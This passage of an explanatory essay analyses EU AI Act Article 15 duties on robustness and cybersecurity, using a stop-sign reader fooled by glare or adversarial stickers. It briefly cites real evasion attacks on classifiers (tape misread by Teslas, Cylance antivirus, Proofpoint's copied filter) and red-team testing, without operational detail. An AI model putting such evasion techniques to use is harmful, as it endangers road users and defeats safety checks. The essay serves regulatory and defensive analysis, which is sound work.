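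The draft standard for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Its chapter on evasion follows the Act's list of measures, from prevention to control. Its chapter on testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. According to the draft, no one can eliminate every risk, which is consistent with the record of broken defences.

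The draft defines an adversarial example oddly, however, as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The Act refers to inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but the draft's definition doesn't mention an attacker, so a smear of dirt on a sign could qualify. A large poster that a car mistakes for a sign might not qualify, though it would still fall under the draft's separate definition of model evasion, which has no size limit.

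Work on a standard for paragraph 4 is harder to trace. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness" but describes its content as transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the same number as "Transparency" and includes no general robustness standard among the major European drafts. It does list an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following that series gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

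In Germany, the public could comment on prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under a temporary fast track adopted by CEN and CENELEC (2025), a positive result at this stage lets them skip the final vote and defer comments to the next edition. If they use the fast track for prEN 18282, even a sound objection to the evasion tests would have to wait until that edition. The European Ombudsman has also criticised the process for its lack of openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

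### A sign missed in glare, then behind stickers

Suppose vehicle law has adopted the Act's high-risk rules word for word. A car that automatically brakes for stop signs misses one because of low sun and another because someone has put stickers on it.

The system would probably count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat lane assistance as a safety component because its failure would endanger people. The same reasoning fits automatic braking. A system that only displays the speed limit is harder to classify, because the Omnibus excludes systems that merely assist the user unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

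Glare comes from the environment, so paragraph 4 applies. The provider could add a map of stop signs or a second camera as a backup. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions as evidence. If the provider drove past 2,000 signs in low sun and the camera missed 40, the miss rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The provider could then show how many of those 40 signs the map supplied.

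Paragraph 5 applies to the stickers. The 2,000 drives provide no evidence about them, because none of those signs carried stickers designed to fool the detector. To test for them, the provider would have to attack its own system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes this kind of test, called red teaming, alongside stress tests and checks for drift. The results are harder to interpret than those of the glare test. If ten sticker designs fail to fool the detector, an eleventh might still work every time. The provider also needs a way to detect attacks once the system is in use, for example by looking for a mapped sign that many passing cars suddenly miss.

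Before the car goes on sale, the provider would have to tell customers about the system's limits. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a duty to include robustness, cybersecurity and their limitations in the instructions for use.

Whether an error or an attack causes a crash makes little difference to who must be told. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points out that attacks can also trigger Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. If the car misses the sign and nobody is harmed, Article 73 requires no report, even if the provider finds the stickers and confirms that they work on every car of that model.

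The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Cars are exempt, but UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to monitor cyberattacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. It is debatable whether stickers on a public sign count as a cyberattack on the car.

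### One fault under both paragraphs

Experts who turn Article 15 into checklists divide it in different ways. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* treats errors and attacks as separate duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* puts drift, attacks and broken components under one heading. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, classifies adversarial examples under robustness even when they are attacks, because they reveal weaknesses that also matter without an attacker. Nolte and colleagues, whom *Regulating AI Agents* cites for a fuller legal analysis, treat both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance.

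The catalogue's reasoning also applies to the strip of tape that made two Teslas read 35 as 85. If dirt in the same place had the same effect, the provider would answer for the same weakness in the model under paragraph 5 when tape caused the error and under paragraph 4 when dirt did. It might never learn which had caused a particular error. The wording doesn't make the paragraphs mutually exclusive, so the sensible reading is that the provider must test for both causes and can't excuse a weakness under one paragraph by pointing to the other.

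The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity still has legal consequences. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. No equivalent rule exists for robustness, so a provider whose security paperwork is already complete has a reason to classify a weakness as a security matter.

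It is also unclear how much resilience is "appropriate". Suppose a sign reader misses 2% of ordinary signs and every sign with a certain sticker, and one sign in a million carries the sticker. Out of a million signs, it would miss about 20,000 ordinary ones and one with the sticker. This count ignores the attacker's ability to choose the junction and how quickly stickers could spread once people learn that they work, so it makes almost any spending on defence look excessive.

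*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how a provider might justify taking no measures against attacks. In its example, a track detector for an autonomous system, the provider may argue that attacks are not relevant, provided that experts in safety, AI and the field of use approve the argument. The detector must still be robust to ordinary disturbances, meaning the adverse conditions specified for its use. Exempting attacks is reasonable if the experts examine who could attack the detector and why, but a lack of recorded attacks would be poor support for the argument.

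*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls for robustness standards that depend on context. A single pass mark would mean little, because a robust accuracy of 74% against pixel changes of up to 8/255 can't be compared with how often a sticker hides a stop sign from an approaching car. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity by name, so benchmarks for resistance to attack may take longer to develop.

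### Recording and repairing evasion faults

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually report it privately to the maker, who prepares a patch. The flaw then gets a number in CVE, a public list that also shows the affected product and versions. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, launched CVE in 1999 and also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

ATLAS has an entry for evading a model, along with defences such as hardening the model and limiting queries. Its case studies include the attack on Cylance's antivirus product and the hijacked camera feed in the Chinese tax fraud. ATLAS catalogues methods rather than faults in particular products, so a company can use it to plan tests, but can't look up whether the model it bought has a known weakness or whether the maker has fixed it.

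CVE entries could include that information, but few describe evasion faults. One exception is CVE-2019-20634, which describes how outsiders could copy the scoring model in Proofpoint's email filter and use the copy to write messages that scored better. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a broader warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, and said it knew of no specific practical solution. Because the warning covers most modern classifiers, it doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them.

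One difficulty is deciding what to count as a flaw. Each successful sticker could be a separate flaw, or all of them could be symptoms of one flaw in the model. Almost every classifier has adversarial examples, so a list of them would never end. Disclosure also depends on private agreements. The researchers who hid stop signs from a commercial car agreed not to name the car, so its owners can't find out that they are affected. But under the Omnibus, if a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider had clearly ruled out such use.

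Retraining is the obvious way to repair a model, but it gives less assurance than a software patch. A programmer patching a missing check can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and confirm that the fix also blocks similar attacks. Retraining changes many parameters at once and moves the decision boundary in places nobody has examined. For example, extra training on ring positions protected KataGo from the known attacker only until that attacker had trained further.

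Retraining can also cause new ordinary errors, as adversarial training did with Magika, so the provider would have to repeat the glare tests as well as the sticker tests. Changes outside the model, such as comparing the camera's output with a map or limiting queries, are closer to a real patch because testers can check them separately.

The Act may discourage providers from repairing older systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. If retraining counted as such a change, a provider that retrained an old model to fix a weakness would have to bring the whole system into line with the Act, and could avoid this by leaving the weakness alone. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether changing only a model's parameters counts as a design change.
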